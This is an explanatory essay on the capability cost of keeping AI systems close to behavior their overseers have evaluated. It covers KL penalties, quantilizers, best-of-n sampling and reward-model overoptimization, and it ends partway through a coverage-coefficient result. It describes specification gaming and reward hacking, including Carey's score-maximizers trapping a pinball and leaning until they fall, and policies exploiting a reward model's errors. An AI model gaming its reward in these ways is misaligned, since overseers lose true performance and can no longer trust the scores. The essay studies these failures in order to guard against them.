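# The capability cost of confining AI to behavior its overseers have evaluated

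## What it means to stay within evaluated behavior

Confining an AI system to evaluated behavior means training or restricting it so that it does only what people have already seen and judged, or something very similar. Developers do this because the scores that guide training are reliable only where someone has checked them, and a wide search for high scores can find bad behavior that scores well. Keeping the system near familiar behavior prevents many such errors but also rules out some good behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue for a strict limit of this kind but concede that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance".

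Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behavior and receives scores for it. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions in each situation, usually a probability distribution. A chatbot's policy, for example, gives a probability to each possible reply to a user's prompt. The support of a policy is the set of behaviors with a probability above zero. An overseer is the person or group, together with any tools they use, whose judgment decides whether behavior is acceptable or good. The evaluated data consists of the behaviors overseers have judged and their judgments.

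Overseers cannot read every reply that a system writes during training, so developers use the evaluated data to train a reward model, which predicts how overseers would judge replies that nobody has read. Training then raises the predicted score while keeping the system close to a base policy, the policy it started from. In the standard recipe in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base policy is usually a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. When the base policy imitates real behavior, such as that of careful humans, the real behavior is the trusted policy. Cohen and colleagues require only that the humans would avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that they be good at everything.

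### Demonstrated, producible and judged

People who talk about "known" behavior tend to conflate what humans have demonstrated, what the base policy can produce, and what overseers have judged. These can differ widely, as they did in the training of InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose recipe later chatbots followed. According to Lambert, OpenAI first taught the model to follow instructions using about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. It then trained the reward model on comparisons between alternative replies to 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the system wrote its own replies to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them, so this stage relied on replies that no person had written or judged.

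Each set can hold things that the others lack. A mathematician can demonstrate a proof that the base policy would almost never write, and the base policy can write abuse that no demonstrator supplied and no overseer has rated. Overseers can also judge replies from another system, so *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the distribution of judged replies its own symbol. Some earlier work equates that distribution with the base policy, and some does not. The judged replies include the loser of every comparison, so a limit that allowed everything overseers had judged would also allow replies they had judged worse.

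The usual technique is to keep the AI close to its base policy. Strictly speaking, this limits what the AI can produce. It keeps the AI within evaluated behavior only to the extent that overseers have evaluated a representative sample of what the base policy does.

### One question, four kinds of answer

Suppose a question has four possible kinds of answer. Overseers have judged the ordinary, good and excellent kinds and know what each is worth. Nobody has judged the fourth kind, and the base policy never gives it. It may be worth 1.0, the top of the scale, or it may be disastrous.

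| Kind of answer | Quality | Probability under the base policy | KL divergence of a policy that always gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.899 | 0.1 nats |
| Good | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 nats |
| Excellent | 0.9 | 0.001 | 6.9 nats |
| Never judged | 1.0 or disastrous | 0 | infinite |

The base policy earns 0.899 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.52, on average. Any improvement has to come from giving the better answers more often, and the last column measures how large a departure that is. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares a new policy with the base policy:

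KL(new ‖ base) = sum over all answers y of new(y) × ln[ new(y) / base(y) ]

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability of giving an answer and the base policy's, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives the excellent answer, which the base policy gives with probability 0.001, has a divergence of 1 × ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats. If the new policy ever gives the fourth kind of answer, which the base policy never gives, the ratio has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite.

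The order of the two policies matters. In the reverse order, from the base policy to the always-excellent policy, the divergence is also infinite, because the base policy gives ordinary answers that the always-excellent policy never gives. Most training methods that keep a system near its base policy use the order in the formula.

Cohen and colleagues note that e to the power of 10 is about 22,026, so a budget of 10 nats lets a policy do in every conversation what the base policy does in about one of 22,000.

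### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit gives zero probability to everything outside the permitted set. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, apply this to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed record of past actions with no new trials. In their formulation, the new policy has probability zero wherever the policy that produced the data has probability zero. An ideal hard limit imposes no further restriction inside the permitted set, as *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes explicit. The new policy may turn the base policy's rarest behavior into its normal behavior without penalty.

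The usual soft limit reduces the predicted score by a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and the base policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a penalty for raising the probability of responses that the base policy was unlikely to give. Lambert reports that it was still the most popular way of restraining training on human feedback in 2026. Many developers of reasoning models have removed it, however, as their training runs have grown longer and their rewards, which often come from checking an answer, have become harder to exploit.

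A KL penalty is in fact hard at the edge and soft inside. No finite score can offset an infinite divergence, so the fourth kind of answer stays excluded, while excellent answers are merely expensive. Han and colleagues put the whole range on one dial. In their formula the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

exp(quality / α) × base probability^(λ/α)

where α is a temperature that keeps the policy somewhat random and λ is the dial. At λ = 0 the base probabilities drop out, apart from the rule that excluded answers stay excluded. At λ = α the formula gives the KL penalty. Larger values approach imitation of the most common behavior. With α = 0.1, the known answers in the example come out as follows.

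| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.52 |
| Hard limit only (λ = 0) | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 0.87 |
| KL penalty (λ = α) | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| Toward imitation (λ = 2α) | 91.6% | 8.4% | under 0.1% | 0.52 |

All of these policies exclude the same fourth answer. The difference between 0.87 and 0.60 comes entirely from the penalty for rarity, which applies to excellent answers only because the base policy rarely gives them. Other restrictions fall elsewhere in this range, such as a quantilizer, which samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base policy's behavior.

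Cohen and colleagues write that bad outcomes that are very unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely under a KL limit. That holds only when the limit is small. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can concentrate all of its allowed divergence on one rare behavior. A limit of one nat lets a policy give the excellent answer 22 percent of the time, about 220 times as often as the base policy does. The same limit can let the probability of a bad behavior rise from one in a billion to about 6 percent, and keeping it below one in a thousand requires a limit of roughly 0.013 nats. Song and colleagues make the general point that this amplification can grow exponentially with the limit.

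They also show that training may not enforce a limit written into the objective. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same KL-penalized objective. But when the comparisons cover only some possible replies, it can produce a policy with infinite divergence from the base policy. Reinforcement learning avoids this by measuring the divergence on replies the new policy generates.

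Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the final step of a language model ordinarily gives every token, and so every finite text, some positive probability. Taken literally, the model's support therefore excludes almost nothing. A usable hard limit needs a cutoff, either a minimum probability or a number of attempts. Wu and colleagues count a question as within a model's reach if at least one of n sampled replies passes a check. By that standard, whether the base policy in the example can give the excellent answer depends on n. The answer has a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. Similarly, the zero in the table stands for a probability too small to matter.

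### What counts as already seen

"Seen" can refer to whole outputs, single steps, situations or outcomes, and the choice changes what a limit forbids. An essay can be new even though every word in it is familiar. A computer command that overseers have approved a thousand times may delete the wrong files on a machine they have never looked at. Cohen and colleagues define unfamiliarity over the entire history of a system's actions and observations. They call an event unprecedented if it has not yet happened, such as the first action that would probably send an email to the White House. They add that makers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A limit on actions alone would miss these cases, since braking and steering are already familiar.

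Whole outputs raise the opposite problem, because almost any reply longer than a stock phrase differs from every earlier one. A rule that permitted only the exact texts in the evaluated data would reduce the system to looking up old answers. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in simulated robot control. Methods that choose only among recorded actions avoid errors about unrecorded ones, but do badly when near-optimal actions are rare in the record. The paper's alternative permits any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. That distance can be shorter around good recorded actions and longer around poor ones, where there is more to gain from looking further.

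This works in robot control because actions there are lists of numbers, such as the forces on each joint, and nearby numbers usually have similar effects. Mao and colleagues guarantee that the circles approximate the true support given enough recorded actions, but halving the radius multiplies the number that suffices by at least 2 to the power of the number of dimensions. Their other guarantee limits how much the *predicted* value of an unrecorded action can differ from that of a recorded action close by, but the true value could still change sharply over the same distance.

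Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an undated article from a website on AI alignment, considers the case where true value does change sharply. Overseers show a system five burritos and ask for another. The permitted set must include a sixth burrito that is not a molecular copy of any of the five but exclude one that contains botulinum toxin, even if none of the rejected examples was poisoned. Nobody could tell the two apart from a photograph. The article therefore proposes comparing burritos by what causes their appearance, namely their ingredients and how someone made them, and preferring shop ingredients and a stove to a novel molecular process.

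The article also gives a numerical example, in which an overseer accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these judgments, and so do "odd numbers from 3 to 19", "primes from 3 to 19" and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". These rules range from one that admits 9 to the power of 999 to one that admits nothing new. The overseer could have had any of them in mind, so any limit that permits new behavior rests on an assumption about which differences matter. If the assumption is wrong, behavior can lie inside the limit and still be unlike anything that overseers have approved.

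### The ceiling

The ceiling that a limit imposes is the gap in true quality between the best permitted policy and the best possible policy. This gap would remain even if every score inside the permitted set were correct. It differs from what Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) call regret in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which is the shortfall of an answer that an algorithm picks using an imperfect reward model and so includes the loss from mistaken scores.

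In the four-answer example, a hard limit permits only the three known kinds of answer. The best permitted policy always gives the excellent answer, for a quality of 0.9. If the fourth kind is good, the best possible policy has a quality of 1.0, so the ceiling is 0.1. If the fourth kind is disastrous, the best possible policy also has a quality of 0.9, so the limit doesn't lower the best achievable quality. The ceiling is therefore at most 0.1.

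That figure is small because overseers already know an excellent answer and the limit allows it. Had they known only ordinary answers, the gap could have been 0.5. A cutoff that excluded every answer rarer than one in a hundred would make the good answer the best one allowed and raise the gap to 0.3. The KL penalty in the table forbids none of the known answers, yet the policy it leads to averages 0.60, 0.40 below the best possible.

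Whether a possible gain of 0.1 justifies lifting the limit depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a bad answer of the fourth kind is worth 0, trying one beats giving the excellent answer only when it has more than a 90 percent chance of being good. If a bad one is worth −10, that chance has to exceed 99 percent.

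## How much can be gained by selecting among trusted behaviors

A system that stays within its limit can still outperform its base policy by choosing that policy's best behaviors more often. But the scores used to select those behaviors may omit something overseers care about, so heavier selection can also cause more harm. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, worked out how to get the highest scores for a given amount of this hidden harm. Taylor called the design a quantilizer.

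### Keeping the top fraction

A quantilizer ranks everything the base policy might do by predicted score. It keeps the best-scoring behaviors that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, then samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. At q = 1 it behaves like the base policy, and as q approaches zero it always picks the highest-scoring behavior the base policy can produce. A developer can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by drawing 1,000 samples from the base policy and choosing one at random from the ten with the highest scores.

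The kept behaviors have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total equal one. A behavior on the cutoff may get less than this, and a discarded behavior gets nothing. For every behavior y, therefore,

new(y) ≤ base(y) / q

No behavior becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now let c(y) be the hidden harm of y, meaning the true quality that it lacks but the score credits to it. Suppose that c(y) is never negative and averages k under the base policy. Then

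sum of new(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/q) × sum of base(y) × c(y) = k/q

A quantilizer limits expected harm even if nobody knows which behaviors are harmful. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, reports that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent of behaviors causes at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm, and one that picks from the top 1 percent causes at most 100 times.

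A quantilizer imposes a stronger kind of limit than a KL limit of one nat, which can let the probability of a one-in-a-billion behavior rise to about 6 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also stays within one nat, because its divergence is never more than ln(1/q), but it can raise the probability of the same behavior only to 2.7 in a billion.

### Why undemonstrated behavior forfeits the guarantee

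Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts Taylor's results in a more general form. True performance is the score plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The system has demonstrations whose average hidden reward is at least −k. The thought behind this condition is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in the demonstrations. If the hidden reward of any behavior is at most c, a quantilizer guarantees

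average true performance ≥ average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With c = 0 this is the limit on hidden harm derived above.

No policy that makes its most amplified behavior 1/q times as likely can guarantee a better result than the quantilizer. The proof for c = 0 considers any policy that does only demonstrated things, and supposes that all of the hidden harm lies in the behavior whose probability the policy has multiplied the most. The demonstrations' average harm is still k, but the policy's is k/q. The policy's average score also cannot exceed the quantilizer's, because the quantilizer already makes the best-scoring behaviors as likely as a factor of 1/q allows.

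A companion theorem covers policies that do something the demonstrators never did. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.01 to an undemonstrated behavior with a hidden loss of m. The demonstrations give no information about m, which could be 10 or 10 billion. The policy loses 0.01m on average, so its worst-case average loss has no upper limit. Carey points out that this affects many methods that combine imitation with score-seeking. When actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles, each exact angle has probability zero under the demonstrations. A method that picks the one angle with the best weighted sum of score and human-likeness can therefore lose without limit.

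The theorem concerns the worst case across every hidden reward that fits the demonstrations, so it doesn't predict that new behavior will go badly. It shows that demonstrations alone cannot limit the loss. Permitting the never-judged answer in the four-answer example requires other information, such as a judgment of that answer or a reason to think that similar answers have similar quality.

### What the guarantee assumes

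The most fragile assumption is that the hidden reward has a low upper limit. Suppose nearly all of the base policy's answers have a small benefit, worth 0.01, that the score ignores, while one answer in a thousand does hidden damage of 10. These almost cancel, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might pick the damaging answer 10 percent of the time and lose about 0.99 on average. The last term of Carey's formula allows for this. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

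Carey also works out which policy has the best guarantee when the hidden reward has no upper limit. In the table, L is the largest possible hidden loss.

| Limits on the hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −L, no upper limit | Full optimization or pure imitation | top score − L, or demonstrators' average score − k |
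| None | Pure imitation | demonstrators' average score − k |

In the second row, the highest-scoring action may be one that nobody has demonstrated, so the worst-case argument for staying within demonstrated behavior holds only if losses could be very large. The argument is weak where a mistake does almost no harm, as when a proof checker rejects a bad proof and the system tries again. In the last row, any departure from the demonstrators, however slight, can cause unlimited loss, because the policy might do less of something with a huge hidden benefit and more of something with a huge hidden harm.

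The base policy must also be trustworthy. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to an unrestrained optimizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base policy. This protection weakens if the people the base policy imitates routinely delegate this way, and it may not exist at all if the base policy is an inaccurate model of their behavior. A uniform base policy, which gives every outcome the same probability, offers even less protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with this kind of base among the decision rules it analyzes for power-seeking.

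*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method related to the quantilizer for developers who have several models that could serve as the base policy but don't know which are safe. The algorithm favors outputs that have a fair probability even under the models least likely to produce them. It declines to answer if it finds none within a set number of tries. The risk stays competitive with that of the safest s models, whichever those are. A smaller s makes the outputs safer but reduces capability because the algorithm refuses more often.

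### The four-answer example

In the four-answer example, the base policy gives ordinary, good and excellent answers (quality 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) with probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001. Suppose the scores equal these qualities, but some individual answers carry hidden harm, which averages k = 0.0001 over all the base policy's answers. One answer in 10,000 with a hidden harm of 1 would produce this average.

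At q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps all of the excellent answers, which make up a tenth of its selection, and the rest are good ones. Expected quality before hidden harm is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. Hidden harm can reduce this by at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, so the guarantee is 0.71. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer keeps only excellent answers. Hidden harm can then reduce expected quality by up to 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

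| q | Share of excellent answers | Expected quality | Guarantee if k = 0.0001 | Guarantee if k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.90 | −0.10 | −9.10 |

Lowering q below 0.001 adds risk without improving the answers. At q = 0.001 the quantilizer already gives only excellent answers, so a smaller q concentrates it on an arbitrary subset of them, and that subset might contain all the harmful ones.

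The best q also depends heavily on k. When k is below 0.0002, the guarantee is highest at q = 0.001. Between 0.0002 and 0.0204, it is highest at q = 0.101, which keeps the good answers along with the excellent ones. Above 0.0204, no selection has a better guarantee than imitation. Overseers therefore need a precise estimate of k before they can safely select only the excellent answers. If each hidden disaster counts as a loss of 1, they would have to examine about 30,000 of the base policy's answers and find no disaster to be 95 percent confident that k is below 0.0001.

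### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Developers more often use best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Hidden harm is therefore at most nk, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Best-of-n selects a little less efficiently than a quantilizer because its samples may not include an excellent answer. With n = 1,000, the four-answer system finds at least one excellent answer 63 percent of the time and otherwise returns a good one. Its expected quality is 0.83 and its guarantee is 0.73, compared with 0.90 and 0.80 for the quantilizer with q = 0.001. The argument also assumes that the score is accurate, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n is open to exploitation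 when a reward model is accurate only on typical samples.

Researchers commonly calculate how far best-of-n departs from the base policy with the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely replies, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always selects the better reply, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every reply is so rare that the n draws are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long passages of text. They also showed that best-of-n beats a single reply from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and found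 that values of n below 1,000 already give very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence.

When the KL penalty is β times the divergence, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to base(y) × exp(score(y)/β), and no other policy with the same divergence has a higher average score. A smaller β weakens the penalty and strengthens the selection. In the four-answer example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the average from 0.60 to 0.74.

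The KL-penalized policy looks worse when the concern is hidden harm. At β = 0.1, it makes excellent answers 32 times as likely as the base policy does. A quantilizer with the same maximum amplification would average 0.71. The quantilizer diverges more from the base policy, by about 2.3 nats against 0.5, because it never gives ordinary answers. The extra 1.8 nats do not weaken the safety guarantee, because k/q depends on the largest amplification and not on the divergence.

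Best-of-n and the KL penalty nonetheless lead to similar policies when there is a lot of selection. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a limit on the distance between them when scores are bounded. A variant that picks among the n draws at random, favoring higher scores, comes even closer to the KL-penalized optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the variant's divergence from that optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A developer can therefore get nearly the same behavior by retraining the model once or by sampling repeatedly each time someone uses it.

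### Why the gains diminish

The amount to be gained depends on how widely the base policy's scores vary. Let σ be their standard deviation, and suppose that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A standard inequality holds for any new policy and any positive number t:

gain in average score ≤ KL/t + (1/t) × ln(base average of exp(t × (score − mean score)))

For normally distributed scores the second term equals tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 KL)/σ, which gives

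gain ≤ σ × √(2 KL)

Mroueh proves this limit for any base policy whose scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and stresses that no algorithm can exceed it. The KL-penalized optimum reaches the limit exactly when scores are normal. Best-of-n falls slightly short, as the next table shows. The gains for 10,000 draws and above come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014), which computes the average maximum of n normal draws. The gain for 100 comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

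| Draws (n) | KL divergence | Largest possible gain | Actual gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 2.7σ | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 4.1σ | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 5.1σ | 4.9σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 19.7 nats | 6.3σ | 6.1σ |

Multiplying the number of draws, n, by 100 raises the gain from 2.5σ to only 3.9σ, and multiplying it by 100 again adds just 1σ. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, and the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain requires raising n to roughly its fourth power. Gains slow because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. A score at least three standard deviations above the mean turns up once in about 740 draws, at least four once in 32,000, and at least five once in 3.5 million.

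The limit on hidden harm, nk, grows in direct proportion to n, with no such slowdown. Suppose σ = 0.1 and k = 0.0001. Best-of-100 then adds 0.25 to the average score and at most 0.01 of hidden harm, while best-of-10,000 adds 0.39 to the score and up to 1.0 of hidden harm. The guaranteed gain, which is the added score minus the limit on harm, peaks at 0.26 with about 300 draws.

Improving the base policy can do more than further sampling. Mroueh observes that if high scores are more common than in a bell curve, the limit rises by a further amount proportional to the divergence. A base policy that imitates a varied group of people, some of them brilliant, leaves more room for selection than one that imitates uniformly competent professionals, even if both have the same average. However, the variety may also bring in hidden harm.

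### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts. Carey compared them with a system that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning system that maximized the score.

| Task | Score given to the system | True performance | What the score-maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
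|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

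In all three tasks, the score-maximizer got high scores but low true performance, and the quantilizers beat it. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Carey's abstract says quantilization outperformed baselines on these tasks, which is right about the score-maximizer but overstates the results against imitation.

The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory might suggest. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball has a hidden reward with an upper limit, because its only hidden consideration is a penalty. The quantilizer therefore has a guarantee only in that task. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorems leave out: the system has only a sample of human behavior, and it learns only an approximation of the selected part. The small datasets make both worse. The top 1 percent is 38 attempts in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball.

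In Video Pinball, stricter selection did not consistently raise even the game score, so the problem there was probably in the learning rather than in a gap between score and true performance. Hopper had the most data, and among the human players a forward lean was correlated with better performance. A quantilizer can therefore perform worse than imitation even when the theorem holds, because its guarantee is only a lower bound and the selected attempts may be too few to learn from.

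### A few bits of choice

One objection is that a quantilizer is just an ordinary optimizer with a very short output of about log₂(1/q) bits, or roughly 7 bits at q = 0.01 and 10 bits at q = 0.001. Suppose the base policy picks strategies at random, so that any strategy describable in n bits turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. The top 1/2ⁿ of draws will then be about as good as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer allowed n bits of output could number 2ⁿ draws from the base policy and output the number of the best one. On this view, anyone who thinks a ten-bit optimizer is too restricted to be useful should think the same of a quantilizer.

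The arithmetic holds up to a small constant, and it agrees with the KL limit, since ln(1/q) nats and log₂(1/q) bits are the same quantity in different units. But it leaves out the options being selected among. If a robot's base policy sends random signals to its joints, making a cup of tea might take 200 bits of selection, and at that q the guarantee k/q is worthless. If the base policy imitates analysts who write an outstanding report once in a thousand attempts, ten bits are enough to get an outstanding report every time, even though the report contains hundreds of thousands of bits. This is because the skill comes from the analysts, and the quantilizer only selects among the reports they might write.

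The objection holds for radically new strategies. A plan that the trusted humans would produce once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts stays out of reach at any q that gives a meaningful guarantee. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index page on a site that mirrors AI alignment forums, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic about modest selection, because best-of-n is already widely used and has almost the same guarantee.

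### Many decisions in a row

The k/q guarantee covers a single decision. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they face a series of decisions. This happens because choices that are individually safe can be harmful in combination. Suppose that two files of a computer program are harmless separately but together open a security hole. If the base policy writes each file once in 1,000 times, independently, it writes the dangerous pair once in a million times. A quantilizer that selects each file separately with q = 0.01 can make each one up to 100 times as likely. It may therefore write each file 10 percent of the time and the pair 1 percent of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as the base policy writes the pair.

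Over m separate decisions, a particular sequence can become (1/q)ᵐ times as likely. If the harms of the decisions simply add up, the total still grows by a factor of at most 1/q. But overseers who don't know what the hidden harms are can seldom rule out harm that arises only from a combination of decisions.

The safe alternative is to apply q to the whole sequence. In the example, selecting among complete programs with q = 0.01 limits the dangerous pair to at most one program in 10,000. But this gives up a lot of capability when the sequence is long. If a task has 100 independent decisions, each with normally distributed scores of standard deviation σ, taking the top 1 percent at every decision gains an average of 2.7σ per decision, or about 267σ in total. The total score for a sequence has a standard deviation of only 10σ, because high and low scores partly cancel, so taking the top 1 percent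 of sequences gains about 27σ. Protecting against harmful combinations this way gives up nine-tenths of the gain here, and 99 percent of it in a task with 10,000 decisions.

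## How errors in the evaluator lower the ceiling

A quantilizer limits hidden harm wherever it lies, but harm doesn't turn up at random in a search for high scores. Some of it comes from the reward model's mistakes, and the replies the model overrates most tend to rank near the top. Reward models learn from judged replies, most of which are typical of the policy that wrote them, so their scores for rare replies are largely extrapolation.

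Average accuracy can hide large errors of this kind. Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except slick answers, which are confident, well-organized replies that reach the wrong conclusion. They deserve a score of 0, but the reward model gives them 1.0, the top score. If the base policy gives a slick answer once in 1,000 replies, the mean squared error is 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. Its square root, a measure of the typical error, is only about 0.03. A developer who checks 500 random replies has a 61 percent chance of seeing no slick answers.

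This version of the four-answer example adds slick answers. The base policy gives ordinary answers (quality 0.5) with probability 0.898, good answers (quality 0.7) with probability 0.1, excellent answers (quality 0.9) with probability 0.001, and slick answers (quality 0) with probability 0.001. Best-of-n sampling then gives these results.

| Draws (n) | Slick answers | Average predicted score | Average true quality |
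|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 35 | 3% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The predicted score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at about 35 draws and then collapses. Raising the predicted score so far that true quality falls is called overoptimization. Underrating excellent answers does much less damage than overrating bad ones. If the reward model gave excellent answers a score of 0, the system would return good ones instead.

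### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the overseers and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized replies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

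The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α measures how fast optimization improves performance at first, and β measures how fast errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and loses the whole gain at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

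Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

They attribute the shape to two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring replies are partly good and partly lucky. When noise varies as much as quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. But if quality and noise both follow normal distributions, true quality still rises with the score, so such noise can't explain the fall. The fall requires the second kind, errors that grow as replies become less like the judged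 ones. For example, if longer replies were better throughout the judged data, a reward model that learned to favor length would keep rewarding it well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as a recurring pattern in training on human feedback: the run looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

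The 2022 experiment left out errors in the overseers' own judgment. Its gold model was right by definition, but human overseers can prefer a reply that only looks good.

### The coverage coefficient

How much a given amount of error can cost depends on how far the best behavior is from the base policy's usual behavior. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient of a target policy:

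C = sum over all answers y of target(y)² / base(y)

This coefficient is the target policy's probability of giving an answer divided by the base policy's, averaged over the answers the target policy gives. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. The base policy has a coefficient of 1. In the four-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer has a coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10, and one that always gives the excellent answer has a coefficient of 1/0.001 = 1,000. A high coefficient means the base policy covers the target policy's behavior poorly.

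The coefficient matters because of a standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the base policy's answers, then

average error on the target policy's answers ≤ √C × ε

With ε = 0.1, a policy with a coefficient of 100 could face an average error of 1.0, the whole quality scale.

Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can fully escape this problem. Take any algorithm that chooses answers using the base policy and an imperfect reward model, and any coefficient C of at least 16 that some policy attains. There is then a case in which the reward model's root-mean-square error is at most ε, yet the algorithm falls short of some policy with a coefficient of at most C by at least

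¼ × √(C × ε²)

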